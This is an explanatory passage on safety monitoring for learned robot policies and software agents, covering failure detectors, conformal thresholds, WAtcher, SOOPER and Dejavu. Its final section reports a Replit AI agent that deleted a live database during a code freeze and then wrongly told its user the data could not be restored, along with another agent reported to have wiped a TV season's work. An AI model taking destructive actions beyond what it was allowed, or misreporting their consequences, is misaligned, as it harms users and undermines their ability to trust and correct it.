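The alarm goes off when the total, *S*, exceeds a threshold. Suppose the usual gap is 1, the allowance is 1.5 and the threshold is 3. If a slippery floor raises the gap to 2.08, *S* grows by 0.58 per step and the alarm goes off at the sixth step. A shove that raises the gap to 5.08 sets off the alarm at once.

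The warning always comes after at least one real step. That is soon enough for a block that slides too far, but too late for a robot that has just driven onto the loose plate in the loading yard. A prediction can also match the outcome by luck. The signal may return to normal once a failure is over. In one of Ward and colleagues' recordings, their model's uncertainty rose before the robot dropped a cable, then fell when the cable was out of view, so an alarm that resets itself would have turned off despite the failure.

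### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Each of these detectors produces a number, and someone has to decide how high is too high. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from runs that the engineers kept out of training:

1. The robot completes *n* normal runs.
2. The program records the highest warning score in each run.
3. It sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where α is the acceptable share of normal runs with a false alarm and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

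*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) set its threshold using 19 successful runs and a target false alarm rate of α = 0.05. The threshold was the score at position 20 × 0.95 = 19 in ascending order, which is the highest of the 19. If a new normal run resembles the others, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one exceeds the threshold at most 5 percent of the time. This bound holds for any kind of score. With fewer than 19 runs, no finite threshold can guarantee a 5 percent rate, and guaranteeing at most one false alarm in 10,000 runs would take 9,999 successful runs.

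The guarantee covers only false alarms in normal runs. It doesn't limit how many dangerous situations the detector misses, so a program that generated warning scores at random would also satisfy it.

It also requires the new run to come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. Statisticians call this exchangeability, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that violations are "all too common". Successive moments in one run depend on each other, so the method above uses a single score per run. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses a score that stays in alarm once it crosses the threshold, so the final value covers the whole run. Neither solution helps if the robot wears out, the sensors drift or the policy changes.

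Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested how well an error limit holds when a robot's behaviour changes. Using 192 recorded transitions from a real Franka arm, they set a limit meant to contain 90 percent of a world model's prediction errors. They calibrated it mostly on small movements and tested it mostly on large ones, which the model predicts less well. As they increased the difference between the calibration and test movements, the share of errors within the limit fell from 90 percent to 82, 69 and then 55. At the largest difference, an alarm set at that limit would have gone off on 45 percent of the arm's steps instead of 10 percent.

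They repaired the limit by giving each calibration example a weight:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{\text{how often the new policy meets } (s,a)}{\text{how often the old policy met } (s,a)}$$

This restored coverage to about 91 percent, but it assumes that the same action in the same state still has the same range of outcomes. If the floor becomes slippery, that assumption fails, and no weighting of recordings from the dry floor can show how far the block now slides. The method also can't compute weights for an action the old policy never took. Even in this favourable test, the strongest correction reduced the 500 calibration examples to the equivalent of about 73.

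### Three kinds of hallucination in MMBench2

Researchers can study these failures more systematically if they control both the training data and the real environment. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, June 2026) introduces MMBench2 for this purpose. The dataset contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot handling, walking and arcade games, with the action and reward at every step. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter model, based on Dreamer 4, on 200 of the tasks.

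They use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what really happens, and they distinguish three kinds:

- **Perceptual:** the model misrepresents the scene before predicting anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may draw the walls of one from its training data.
- **Action-ignoring:** the predicted future hardly changes when the action does.
- **Scene-diverging:** the imagined rollout drifts into impossible events, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a point in Pong.

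Hansen and Wang also developed three warning signals that need no extra training. The first converts a predicted state into an image and back, then measures how much the state has changed. The second measures how much the prediction shifts while the model is still refining it. The third generates several predictions from different random starting points and compares them. Fast scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the amount of motion.

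On about 9,000 sequences from outside the training data, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in strength with the real error of the rollout. The researchers also tested how well the signals identify hallucinations. A score of 1 in the table means that hallucinating cases always rank above the others, and 0.5 is chance:

| Signal | Ignored actions | Diverging scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Change after converting to an image and back | 0.887 | 0.919 |
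| Instability during refinement | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Spread between random starting points | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance from the nearest training data | 0.814 | 0.731 |

These scores are high, but the amount of motion alone scores almost as high for diverging scenes. Hansen and Wang also group the results by task, so the table is better evidence about which tasks a model handles badly than about when a particular rollout goes wrong.

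According to the study, hallucination is mainly a problem of missing data. Collecting 50 new rollouts per task where the warning signal was high raised performance on the ten unseen tasks from 0.276 to 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.362 achieved with expert data. This is a good way to improve the model in a simulator, but it is risky on a real machine. The study used no real robots, whose noisy sensors could weaken the warning signals.

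### WAtcher checks an action before the robot takes it

None of the MMBench2 signals can tell a robot that a correctly predicted action will hurt someone. Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, published in November 2026, trained a detector for danger itself. It works as follows:

1. The robot's policy proposes 16 movement commands, about a second of motion.
2. The policy's own video model imagines the result of those commands.
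3. Safe-Guard, a small separate network, reads the current images, the imagined ones, the robot's joint positions and the commands, and estimates the risk.
4. If the risk is below a threshold, the robot carries out the commands. Otherwise it backs away a short distance, looks again and receives a new proposal. In simulation, three rejections in a row trigger a protective stop.

The check adds 32 milliseconds to each decision. Safe-Guard learned from 25,434 short examples, 7,392 of them hazardous, nearly all from simulators. To make them, a program altered successful movements, ran the altered versions and labelled what happened, such as a collision, a dropped object or a knife touching a hand.

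On 1,352 new examples, Safe-Guard caught 92.5 percent of the hazards and wrongly rejected 8.1 percent of the safe movements. On four tasks missing from its training, its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on hazardous and safe movements, fell from 92.1 to 75.9 percent. The table shows what this meant when the robot acted on the warnings:

| Test | Runs with a hazard, no check | Runs with a hazard, Safe-Guard |
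|---|---|---|
| Simulation, four training tasks, 400 runs | 27.0% | 10.8% |
| Simulation, four unseen tasks, 400 runs | 29.8% | 17.3% |
| Real UR7e arm, staged hazards, 60 runs | 43 of 60 | 6 of 60 |

The robot completed about as many simulated tasks as before. Rejecting movements at random at the same rate barely reduced the hazards, so the benefit came from which movements were rejected.

In the real trials, a bottle stood in the arm's path, a cup sat near the table's edge, or the arm approached so low that it would hit the table. Safe-Guard raised false alarms in only 3 of 60 runs without a hazard. But it first needed 258 human-checked examples from the real arm. A version trained only in simulation left 25 hazards, and one trained only on the real examples left 23. Safe-Guard had also already learned about the kinds of hazard staged in the trials.

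Safe-Guard is useful for filtering out familiar accidents but is a poor defence against hazards its video model doesn't cover. The policy and the check both depend on that model, and Shan and colleagues acknowledge that if it can't predict a hazard, the policy may propose the dangerous movement and Safe-Guard may accept it. On real images, the predicted video also blurs beyond about 0.3 seconds, while Safe-Guard checks a frame about a second ahead.

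### Why most alarms are false

In another set of 400 simulated runs, an earlier version of Safe-Guard checked 9,936 proposed movements, of which 178 were hazardous. It rejected 146 of the hazardous movements and 520 safe ones, so 78 percent of its alarms were false. Most alarms were false even though it rejected only 5 percent of the safe movements, because there were 55 times as many safe movements as hazardous ones.

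Rarer events make this much worse. Suppose 1 decision in 10,000 lies outside the model's coverage, and a detector catches 95 percent of those decisions but also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the rest. In a million decisions:

- 100 lie outside coverage, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 lie inside coverage, and the detector raises 9,999 false alarms.

The probability that an alarm is real is therefore:

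$$P(\text{outside}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx \frac{1}{106}$$

At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100, a robot that makes ten decisions a second would raise about 360 false alarms an hour. For half the alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

Engineers could require two alarms in a row. If the errors were independent and each unfamiliar situation lasted for two decisions, about 47 percent of the double alarms would be real. But glare on a lens can last for hundreds of images, so false alarms tend to come in groups. Waiting for the second alarm also takes time.

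Whether a 1 in 106 detector is useful depends on how disruptive it is to respond to an alarm. In WAtcher's simulated tests, a false alarm triggered a retreat that lasted 1.4 seconds on average. That delay is acceptable for a robot arm occasionally, but not every ten seconds. If every alarm called a person, that person would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

### Fallback control

An alarm prevents harm only if it triggers a safer response. Control engineers often use the Simplex design, which combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. The complex controller may be a learned policy that nobody can verify. The switch lets the complex controller act only while the fallback could still bring the machine to safety from wherever the next action leads.

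Seo and colleagues built a related system, UNISafe, that learns both the fallback and the switching rule inside a world model. It gives each imagined state a safety margin:

$$m = \min\{\,\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\,\}$$

Here ℓ(*z*) is negative when the model predicts a known failure, *u* is the ensemble disagreement, ε is a conformal threshold for *u*, and κ sets the scale. The margin is negative if the model predicts a failure or if its prediction is too uncertain to trust. UNISafe estimates the lowest margin the robot would reach if it acted as safely as possible from then on. If the policy's next action would bring this estimate close to zero, the fallback takes over.

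In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, the policy alone failed 41 percent of the time. A filter that accounted for only known failures reduced this to 30 percent, and UNISafe reduced it to 20 percent. The robot also ran out of time more often, in 8 percent of attempts instead of 1 percent.

UNISafe's fallback is a learned policy, so it lacks the independent verification that the Simplex design relies on. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it. A verified fallback has a similar weakness, because engineers verify it against a model of the machine, and the alarm may mean that this model is no longer accurate.

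### The last moment for recovery

Seo and colleagues' simulated car shows why a correct alarm can be useless. The car always moves at 1 metre per second and turns by at most 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 1/1.25 = 0.8 metres. If it is heading straight at a wall, it has to start turning at least 0.8 metres away. In one test, the safe corridor extended only 0.6 metres to either side of its centre line. A car on the centre line that points straight at the edge is still in the safe area, but it can't turn sharply enough to stay there.

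For a robot that can brake, the distance it needs is:

$$D = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay before it brakes, and *a* is its braking deceleration. Suppose a delivery robot drives at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and checks its predictions ten times a second. If the cumulative alarm takes six steps, or 0.6 seconds, the robot travels 1.2 metres before braking and 1 metre while braking, for a total of 2.2 metres. A slippery floor could both cause the alarm and reduce the braking deceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared, which would increase the total to 5.2 metres.

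A check before each action can also come too late. Of the same 400 runs with the earlier version of Safe-Guard, 39 still had a hazard. In 12 of those, a movement that Safe-Guard had accepted set up the accident, for example by leaving an object about to tip over. Shan and colleagues also tested an imaginary perfect detector that rejected every movement that would cause harm during the movement itself, and no others. Hazards still occurred in about 4 percent of runs in varied scenes, because some accidents developed after the movement ended.

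Engineers therefore need to measure how early a detector warns as well as how often. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this, but points out that a detector can score well on speed by raising an alarm at the start of every run. The useful measure is how many failures the detector catches while recovery is still possible, at a false-alarm rate the robot's users can tolerate.

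### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is usually the safest response for a robot arm over an empty table, but it can be dangerous for other machines. A walking robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over, a drone that switches off its motors drops, and a car that stops on a railway crossing could be hit by a train. Even for WAtcher's arms, 2 of the 39 remaining hazards began during a retreat or a protective stop.

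The right response to an alarm depends on the machine's state, so engineers have to work it out in advance. A walking robot may need to finish its step and then crouch. A drone may need to hover or land, and it needs enough battery for either. The Cruise car pulled over after a collision, as planned, but that was the wrong response because a person was underneath it.

Asking a person for help works only if the machine can wait safely. A remote worker who needs five seconds to connect can't help a robot that will fall in half a second. People also give wrong answers, as the Waymo worker did about the school bus.

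Slowing down is often a good first response to a weak alarm, because it gives the detector and any human helper more time. Halving the delivery robot's speed halves the distance it covers during the delay and cuts its braking distance to a quarter. On the slippery floor, it would then stop in 1.6 metres instead of 5.2.

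## Moving from simulation to first real use

The first run of a simulator-trained policy on a real machine is still exploration, because the engineers don't yet know whether its actions are harmful there. Tangri and Calliess write that engineers currently decide this by unquantified judgement or by running trials of the policy whose safety is in doubt.

Researchers have proposed three ways to make the move from simulation to real use less dangerous. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) and *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) add intermediate stages in which the robot practises with protection or tries its most cautious policies first. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, a method that lets the policy keep learning in reality while a cautious older policy can take over. Dejavu (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) uses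 recordings of a policy already in service to estimate, before a new policy acts, how much harm it would do.

| Method | What has to be safe at the start | Data used after simulator training, in the published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sim-to-Lab-to-Real | A backup policy trained in simulation | Up to about 1,000 practice rooms (themselves simulated) |
| SafeAPT | Some policies in a large simulator-trained collection | 15 real attempts per experiment |
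| SOOPER | One cautious policy, from a simulator or from recordings | Repeated real runs of the policy that is learning |
| Dejavu | A policy already in service | 0.8 to 9.6 million recorded steps of that policy (in simulated stand-ins for reality) |

### A laboratory stage

Hsu and colleagues use a training stage called Lab, modeled on carmakers' practice of trying new systems on a test track before public roads. In the first stage, Sim, a robot learns to cross rooms with randomly arranged furniture, and collisions don't matter. In the Lab stage, it trains further in rooms like those where it will work, and the aim is to avoid collisions during training too.

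The robot has two policies. One heads for the goal, and the other, the backup policy, only avoids obstacles. A learned function estimates how close the robot will come to an obstacle after a proposed action:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\max\big\{\,g(s_t),\;\min_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')\,\big\}$$

Here *g* is the negative of the distance to the nearest obstacle, so −0.5 means half a metre of clearance. *Q* is the worst value *g* will reach if the robot takes the action and then steers as safely as it can. If the robot is half a metre from a chair and its next action would bring it within 8 cm of the chair however well it steered afterwards, *Q* is −0.08. If the engineers want a margin of 10 cm, the backup policy takes over.

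This function can learn from near misses because every distance is informative. Earlier methods recorded only whether a collision happened, so they needed collisions to learn. Across five Lab settings, the new method had 4 to 77 percent fewer collisions during training than earlier methods.

A wider margin isn't always safer. In the most realistic rooms, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 68 percent of tests with a margin of 0.05, 79 percent with 0.10 and 76 percent with 0.15. In one run with the widest margin, the backup policy steered the robot away from its target and towards a wall, then failed to get it out. *Shield-Loco* (2026) notes that systems with this kind of learned backup policy work well in situations like those in their training but remain vulnerable in others.

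After the Lab stage, a statistical bound limits how much worse the robot can do in new rooms. Training produces a mixture of policies instead of a single one, and each run draws one at random. If *P*₀ is the mixture after Sim and *P* the mixture after Lab, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$R_{\text{new rooms}} \;\ge\; R_{\text{lab}} - \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

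*R* is the average success rate, *N* is the number of Lab rooms, and KL measures how far Lab training changed the mixture. The subtraction guards against policies that fit only the rooms they practised in. At 99 percent confidence, it is about 19 percentage points with 100 rooms and 7 points with 1,000, even if Lab training didn't change the mixture. Hsu and colleagues used a slightly tighter version and say a useful bound needs at least a few hundred rooms.

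In the realistic rooms, the bound guaranteed that the robot would avoid collisions in at least 79 percent of new rooms. Without the backup policy, the guarantee was 37 percent. Even the higher guarantee, which permits collisions in about one room in five, is far too weak for a robot in a house with children.

The bound also assumes that the new rooms come from the same source as the Lab rooms. In these experiments the Lab was a simulator, so the bound applies to new simulated rooms, and to real homes only as far as they resemble the simulated ones. A four-legged robot then made three runs in each of ten real indoor spaces, and the results reportedly agreed with the bound. This is encouraging, but thirty runs can't replace practice in hundreds of real rooms.

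### Trying the most cautious policies first

SafeAPT prepares many policies in simulation and then chooses among them on the real robot. In the main test, a robot arm hits an ice hockey puck across a whiteboard. The puck should stop near a target without coming too close to the edge, and the robot is not given the board's friction.

1. In simulation, a search program divides the table into small cells and looks for a shot that ends in each one. It tests every shot under many levels of friction and keeps the one whose worst result is safest.
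2. On the real robot, two statistical models predict the reward and the safety score of each stored shot. They start from the simulated results.
3. The program rules out every shot that might be unsafe and picks the most promising of the rest.
4. The robot plays the shot, and both models learn from the result.

The rule in step 3 requires:

$$\mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x) \;\ge\; \lambda$$

Here μ is the predicted safety score of shot *x*, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and λ is the lowest acceptable score. A larger κ makes the robot more cautious. In a simulated landing on an asteroid of unknown gravity, the craft had to hover at 100 metres without dropping below 40. It first hovered at about 200 metres, because the model's predictions for lower heights were too uncertain, and then gradually descended.

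The real arm never broke the safety limit in eight experiments of 15 shots each. When Kaushik and colleagues removed the learned safety model and trusted the simulated scores, the arm broke the limit an average of 4.4 times per experiment. When they prepared the shots in simulation with only one level of friction, it broke the limit 3 times. Staying within the limit therefore required both the varied simulators and the real measurements.

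By the rule of three, 120 shots without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of up to 2.5 percent. The method's own limit is similar. With κ = 2, the chance of a violation is at most 2.3 percent per shot if the safety model is accurate. Over 15 independent shots, that could add up to a 29 percent chance of at least one violation. A puck near the edge of a table does no harm, but a robot that risks breaking something at each attempt needs a limit on the total risk across attempts.

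### Learning with a policy to fall back on

SOOPER combines SPiDR's kind of pessimism with cautious exploration on the real machine, as As and colleagues had suggested.

It starts from a cautious policy, which may come from a simulator or from recordings. Before each real action, the program adds up the safety cost so far and a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come. The new policy may act only if the sum is below the budget *d*:

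$$c_{\text{so far}} + \gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t) < d$$

*Q* is the estimated cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy, plus a penalty for ensemble disagreement. Suppose the budget is 5, the robot has used 2, and discounting is negligible. If *Q* is 2.5, the total is 4.5, so the new policy may act. If *Q* is 3.5, the total is 5.5, so the cautious policy takes over.

The new policy practises in a world model learned from the real runs. An imagined rollout ends wherever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned from there. This rewards the agent for finding better behaviour that doesn't trigger the switch. The agent also receives a bonus for actions whose outcomes the models disagree about. This bonus alone could lead a robot into danger, but the switching rule keeps the exploration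 within the budget. As real data accumulate, the models disagree less and the cautious policy takes over less often.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car, with 60 control decisions a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The cautious policy, trained in a physics simulator, took a wide, slow route. Across five training runs, the reward roughly doubled and the measured safety cost stayed within its limit throughout. SOOPER also stayed within its limit in five simulated tasks where the physics changed after the cautious policy was trained.

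A theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every training run meets the budget, provided the real physics is smooth and always lies within the models' plausible range. A hazard that all the models omit, such as the loose steel plate in the loading yard, violates that assumption. The theorem also requires the cautious policy to be safe from any state in which it takes over from the new one. A policy that has only driven slowly may be unable to recover a car that is already skidding.

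### Estimating a policy's cost before it acts

With SOOPER, the new policy has to act in the real world before anyone has measured its real cost. Dejavu estimates that cost from recordings of the old policy.

Suppose a delivery robot takes a shortcut on 20 of 100 trips. The average safety cost is 2 on the shortcut and 0.5 on the normal route, so the average over all trips is 0.8. A new policy would take the shortcut 40 percent of the time. Nobody has to run it to estimate its cost. Each recorded shortcut counts double, because the new policy would take it twice as often, and each normal trip counts 60/80 = 0.75 times:

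$$\frac{20\times 2\times 2 \;+\; 80\times 0.75\times 0.5}{100} = 1.1$$

For a longer recording, the program multiplies such ratios, one for each action. If π is the old policy and π̃ the candidate, then:

$$\rho_t=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}, \qquad X=\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t\,\min(\rho_t,\rho_{\max})\,c_t$$

*X* is the reweighted cost of one recording of *H* steps, and the average of *X* estimates the candidate's real cost. The estimate needs no simulator because the transition model doesn't appear in the formula. Both policies would face the same physics, so the model's probabilities cancel when the program divides the recording's probability under one policy by its probability under the other.

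The weights can become very large. If the candidate is 10 percent more likely than the old policy to choose each recorded action, the weight after 100 actions is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. A single recording could then determine the result. Dejavu penalizes candidates during training for moving far from the old policy, and it caps the weight at about 2.7.

### Betting that a candidate is safe

An estimate below the limit could be luck, so Tangri and Calliess put the candidate through a test that works like a series of bets. The program starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and stakes some of it on each new recording:

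$$K_n = K_{n-1}\big(1+\lambda_n\,(m-Y_n)\big)$$

*Y* is the reweighted cost as a fraction of its largest possible value, and *m* is the safety limit on the same scale. The program chooses the stake λ before it reads the recording, then wins money if the cost is below the limit and loses money if it is above.

If the candidate's true cost exceeds the limit, the bets lose money on average, and the chance that a starting stake of 1 unit ever grows to 1/α is at most α. With α = 2.5 percent, the candidate passes when the stake reaches 40 units. The guarantee holds however often engineers check, so they can look after each batch of recordings and stop as soon as the candidate passes. An ordinary statistical test used this way would wrongly pass candidates more often than its stated error rate.

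A company that updates its robots for years will run many such tests, and a 2.5 percent risk at each one would add up. Dejavu therefore divides a single lifetime allowance among them. In the basic schedule, the test with number *k*, counting from zero, gets:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha}{(k+1)(k+2)}$$

With a lifetime allowance of 5 percent, the first three tests get 2.5, 0.83 and 0.42 percent, and the shares never add up to more than 5 percent however many tests follow. The money needed to pass rises from 40 to 120 and then 240, but the number of recordings needed grows only with the logarithm of that amount. With everything else equal, the third test needs only about 50 percent more recordings than the first.

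Dejavu improves on this schedule in two ways. When a candidate passes, its share of the allowance carries over to the next test, so many successes in a row don't shrink the shares towards zero. The next candidate can also use the same recordings if the previous one failed. A candidate that passes replaces the old policy, and recording starts again.

The quality of the simulator affects only how much data this takes. A simulator that underestimates cost produces candidates whose real cost is close to or above the limit. A candidate just below the limit needs more recordings to pass, and in the worst case, halving its distance from the limit quadruples the number needed. With a very bad simulator, nearly every candidate fails and the old policy stays in use.

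### Three benchmarks and a comparison with SPiDR

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks. In the first, a two-legged runner received a penalty of 1 for every step above 3.21 metres per second. In the second, an agent had to reach a goal among 16 hazard zones, and in the third, an agent had to cross a small frozen lake without touching icy tiles. The "real" environments were also simulated, but their physics differed from the training simulator's. For example, the runner's motors were 10 to 30 percent stronger. The researchers repeated each experiment 20 times and allowed a lifetime failure rate of 10 percent, with 2.5 percentage points of that allotted to the starting policy.

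| Method | Kept to the safety limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learning directly in the "real" environment (CPO) | Often not | Highest |
| An older statistical test (HCPI) | Yes | Hardly improved |
| SPiDR | Yes | Lower than Dejavu |
| Dejavu | Within its failure allowance | Highest of the safe methods |

SPiDR deployed every newly trained policy without testing it first, and the size of its penalty had to be tuned for each task. The researchers tried several values and checked the resulting policies in the "real" environment. On a physical robot, those checks would be the kind of trial that Dejavu avoids. Dejavu used the same main settings on all three tasks.

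Not counting the tuning trials, SPiDR used no recorded data, while Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million steps for the runner, 8.65 million for the hazard zones and 0.8 million for the lake. A robot that acts 50 times a second would take about 53 hours to record 9.57 million steps. That is practical for a machine already doing useful work, since its normal operation produces the recordings, but it is a long wait for a prototype.

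These experiments can't confirm the failure rate precisely, since even 20 runs without a violation would be consistent with a true rate of 14 percent. So the case for the 10 percent limit depends on the proof, which holds only under certain conditions.

### When the guarantee applies

*A safe policy to begin with.* Dejavu can't approve the first policy that a machine ever runs. Engineers have to know that it is safe by design or measure its cost in real runs, as the researchers did. A new kind of robot therefore still needs one of the other methods for its first use. The starting policy also has to vary its actions, because a hand-written controller that always responds to a situation in the same way provides no evidence about any other response.

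*Bounded costs.* The designer must set a maximum cost per step, and a higher maximum requires more recordings. With the runner's settings and a 2.5 percent allowance, a candidate with no recorded cost would need about 390 recordings of 1,000 steps each, because the test has to allow for costs that the recordings may have missed. If the designer raised the maximum from 1 to 100 to represent a catastrophe, the candidate would need about 40,000 recordings.

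The proof assumes that the physics stays the same and that each run starts afresh under the same conditions, so recordings from summer can't support a policy that will drive on ice. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many machines operate without resets in changing surroundings.

*Enough overlap between the old behaviour and the new.* The proof requires that no weight exceeds the cap. When one does, the program gives that recording too little weight and may underestimate the cost. The share of the total weight that remained after capping was 80 percent for the runner, 92 percent for the hazard zones and 98 percent for the lake, so the condition did not strictly hold in any of the three. Separate evaluations of the deployed policies showed that Dejavu still kept within its allowance.

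The loading yard shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the old policy crosses the steel plate in 1 run out of 10,000 and the candidate would cross it in 1 out of 10. Falling into the pit has a total cost of 100, and the limit is 5. The candidate's real cost is therefore 10, twice the limit. But 1,000 recordings of the old policy have a 90 percent chance of containing no crossing, in which case the candidate would pass with an estimated cost of zero. If a crossing did appear, it should count 1,000 times, but the cap would reduce that to less than 3.

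In this example, about 90 percent of the weight would remain after the cap, which is better than the runner's figure. A loss of that size may therefore be harmless or may hide a fatal fall, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone. If the condition had held strictly, the candidate could have crossed the plate at most 2.7 times as often as the old policy, and the guarantee would have been correct.

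### One irreversible event

Even when every condition holds, the guarantee applies to the expected cost. The limits in the three benchmarks were 5, 8 and 1.4, and each violation added 1 to the cost, so a policy could break the rules several times in every run and still count as safe. That is reasonable when the violation is running slightly too fast, but a robot can be destroyed only once per run. If destroying it also adds 1 and the limit is 5, a policy that destroys the robot in every run stays within the limit.

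Discounting weakens the limit further, since harm late in a run hardly counts.

Engineers could count irreversible events separately, scoring each one as 1 without discounting and setting a very low limit. The test would then need far more data. Showing that a candidate destroys the robot in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs would take about 200,000 recordings without such an event, using Dejavu's settings and a 2.5 percent allowance. Under the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 runs of the candidate itself without such an event, but those runs would expose the robot to the candidate's mistakes. In either case, the limit would still permit some destruction.

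SOOPER has the same weakness because its budget also limits an average, and Wendl and colleagues name limits on particular states as an open problem. Other methods enforce a rule at every step, such as a minimum distance from a person. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It weakens any command that would move the robot closer to a forbidden region and leaves commands that move it away unchanged. They tested this version only in simulation, but an earlier one has supported further training on a real air hockey robot.

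A rule of this kind can forbid a single event, which a limit on the average can't. But such methods usually need an accurate model of the robot's motion or a hand-written description of the danger, as Magliano and colleagues point out. Some versions learn the description from data, so they depend on what the data contain.

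## Simulated environments for software agents

A software agent is a language model that operates other programs by clicking and typing on web pages or by sending commands. It can delete a customer database, pay an invoice or publish a message. Some actions like these can be undone, but an email can't be taken back once someone has read it.

Software seems well suited to simulated exploration because a copy of a program runs the same code as the original, so engineers have no friction or contact forces to estimate. But an agent's mistakes often cause harm outside the program, at a bank or in a customer's inbox, and the copy doesn't reproduce those outside systems.

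### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to recover it.

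Lemkin's company, SaaStr, says the biggest cause was a shared database. The test and customer versions used the same data, which the team had never suspected. The team had also given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. Even an agent that ignores warnings can't delete a live database it has no access to. Replit has since separated the test and live databases, and its documentation describes one for development and another for the published app.

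Other deletions may have been permanent. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* describes a postponed premiere and "hundreds of days" of lost production work.

### Copies, imitations and predictions

Developers have three main substitutes for the real software, and each leaves out something different.

An isolated copy runs the real program on a separate machine with test data. WebArena, a common benchmark, hosts working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. Such a copy has the program's own rules and bugs but no real customers, and it can be slow to run and reset. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) could run only four WebArena sessions at once, despite a lot of engineering work, and had to restart the servers by hand. By comparison, ANYmal's training ran thousands of simulated robots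 at once.

A hand-built imitation is a simpler program that behaves like the real one in the ways its programmers chose. WebShop imitates an online store with 1.18 million real products. An agent can search, choose options and buy, but the task ends with the purchase, so the agent never deals with late parcels or refused refunds.

A language model can replace the software by reading the agent's command and writing what the software would probably return. This can simulate almost any software without installing or running it, but the model may lack information about a particular company's settings, and it can produce results the real software would not return.

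### ToolEmu

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, an early system of this last kind that looked for dangerous behaviour instead of training agents. GPT-4 simulated tools such as email and banking software, and one version deliberately set up situations in which the agent was likely to go wrong. GPT-4, given a separate prompt, then judged whether the agent had done something risky.

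ToolEmu's benchmark had 144 test cases and 36 sets of tools. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9 percent of cases, according to the automatic judge. Human reviewers judged 68.8 percent of the failures realistic, so nearly a third of the warnings were false. That is tolerable for a tool that searches for failures, since an engineer can discard a false warning. The figure does not measure how many dangers ToolEmu missed, and the agents it tested are long out of date.

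### Predicting a web action before taking it

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, used a language model's predictions while the agent was working. Their system, WebDreamer, repeats four steps:

1. The agent lists several possible actions and drops the irrelevant ones.
2. A language model describes how the page would change after each remaining action.
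3. GPT-4o scores each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The program averages the scores over several predictions.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest average, looks at the real page and starts again.

The researchers compared this with an agent that acts without predicting, and with one that tries actions for real and backtracks when they don't work out. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, with GPT-4o making the predictions:

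| Method | VisualWebArena (copies of sites) | Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | Mind2Web-Live (live sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Trying and backtracking | 26.2% | – | – |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |

Trying actions and backtracking worked best on copies of websites, but it requires resetting the site, which nobody can do with a live shop. WebDreamer got most of the benefit without the extra real actions. The live tests had only 100 and 104 tasks, and the gain on Mind2Web-Live was five tasks.

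Looking one step ahead worked best. With two or three steps, the model generated helpful next actions that weren't available on the page it had predicted, so every option looked fairly good. One step can be enough to catch a mistaken order just before the agent submits it, but is less useful when a harmless-looking change to a setting causes trouble several pages later.

The scores measure progress on the task and include no separate penalty for unsafe actions, so an action that finishes the job but also deletes something unrelated could still score 1. Gu and colleagues report how many tasks the agents completed, but not how many irreversible mistakes they made. The experiment therefore shows that prediction helps an agent choose actions, but doesn't measure how much harm prediction prevents.

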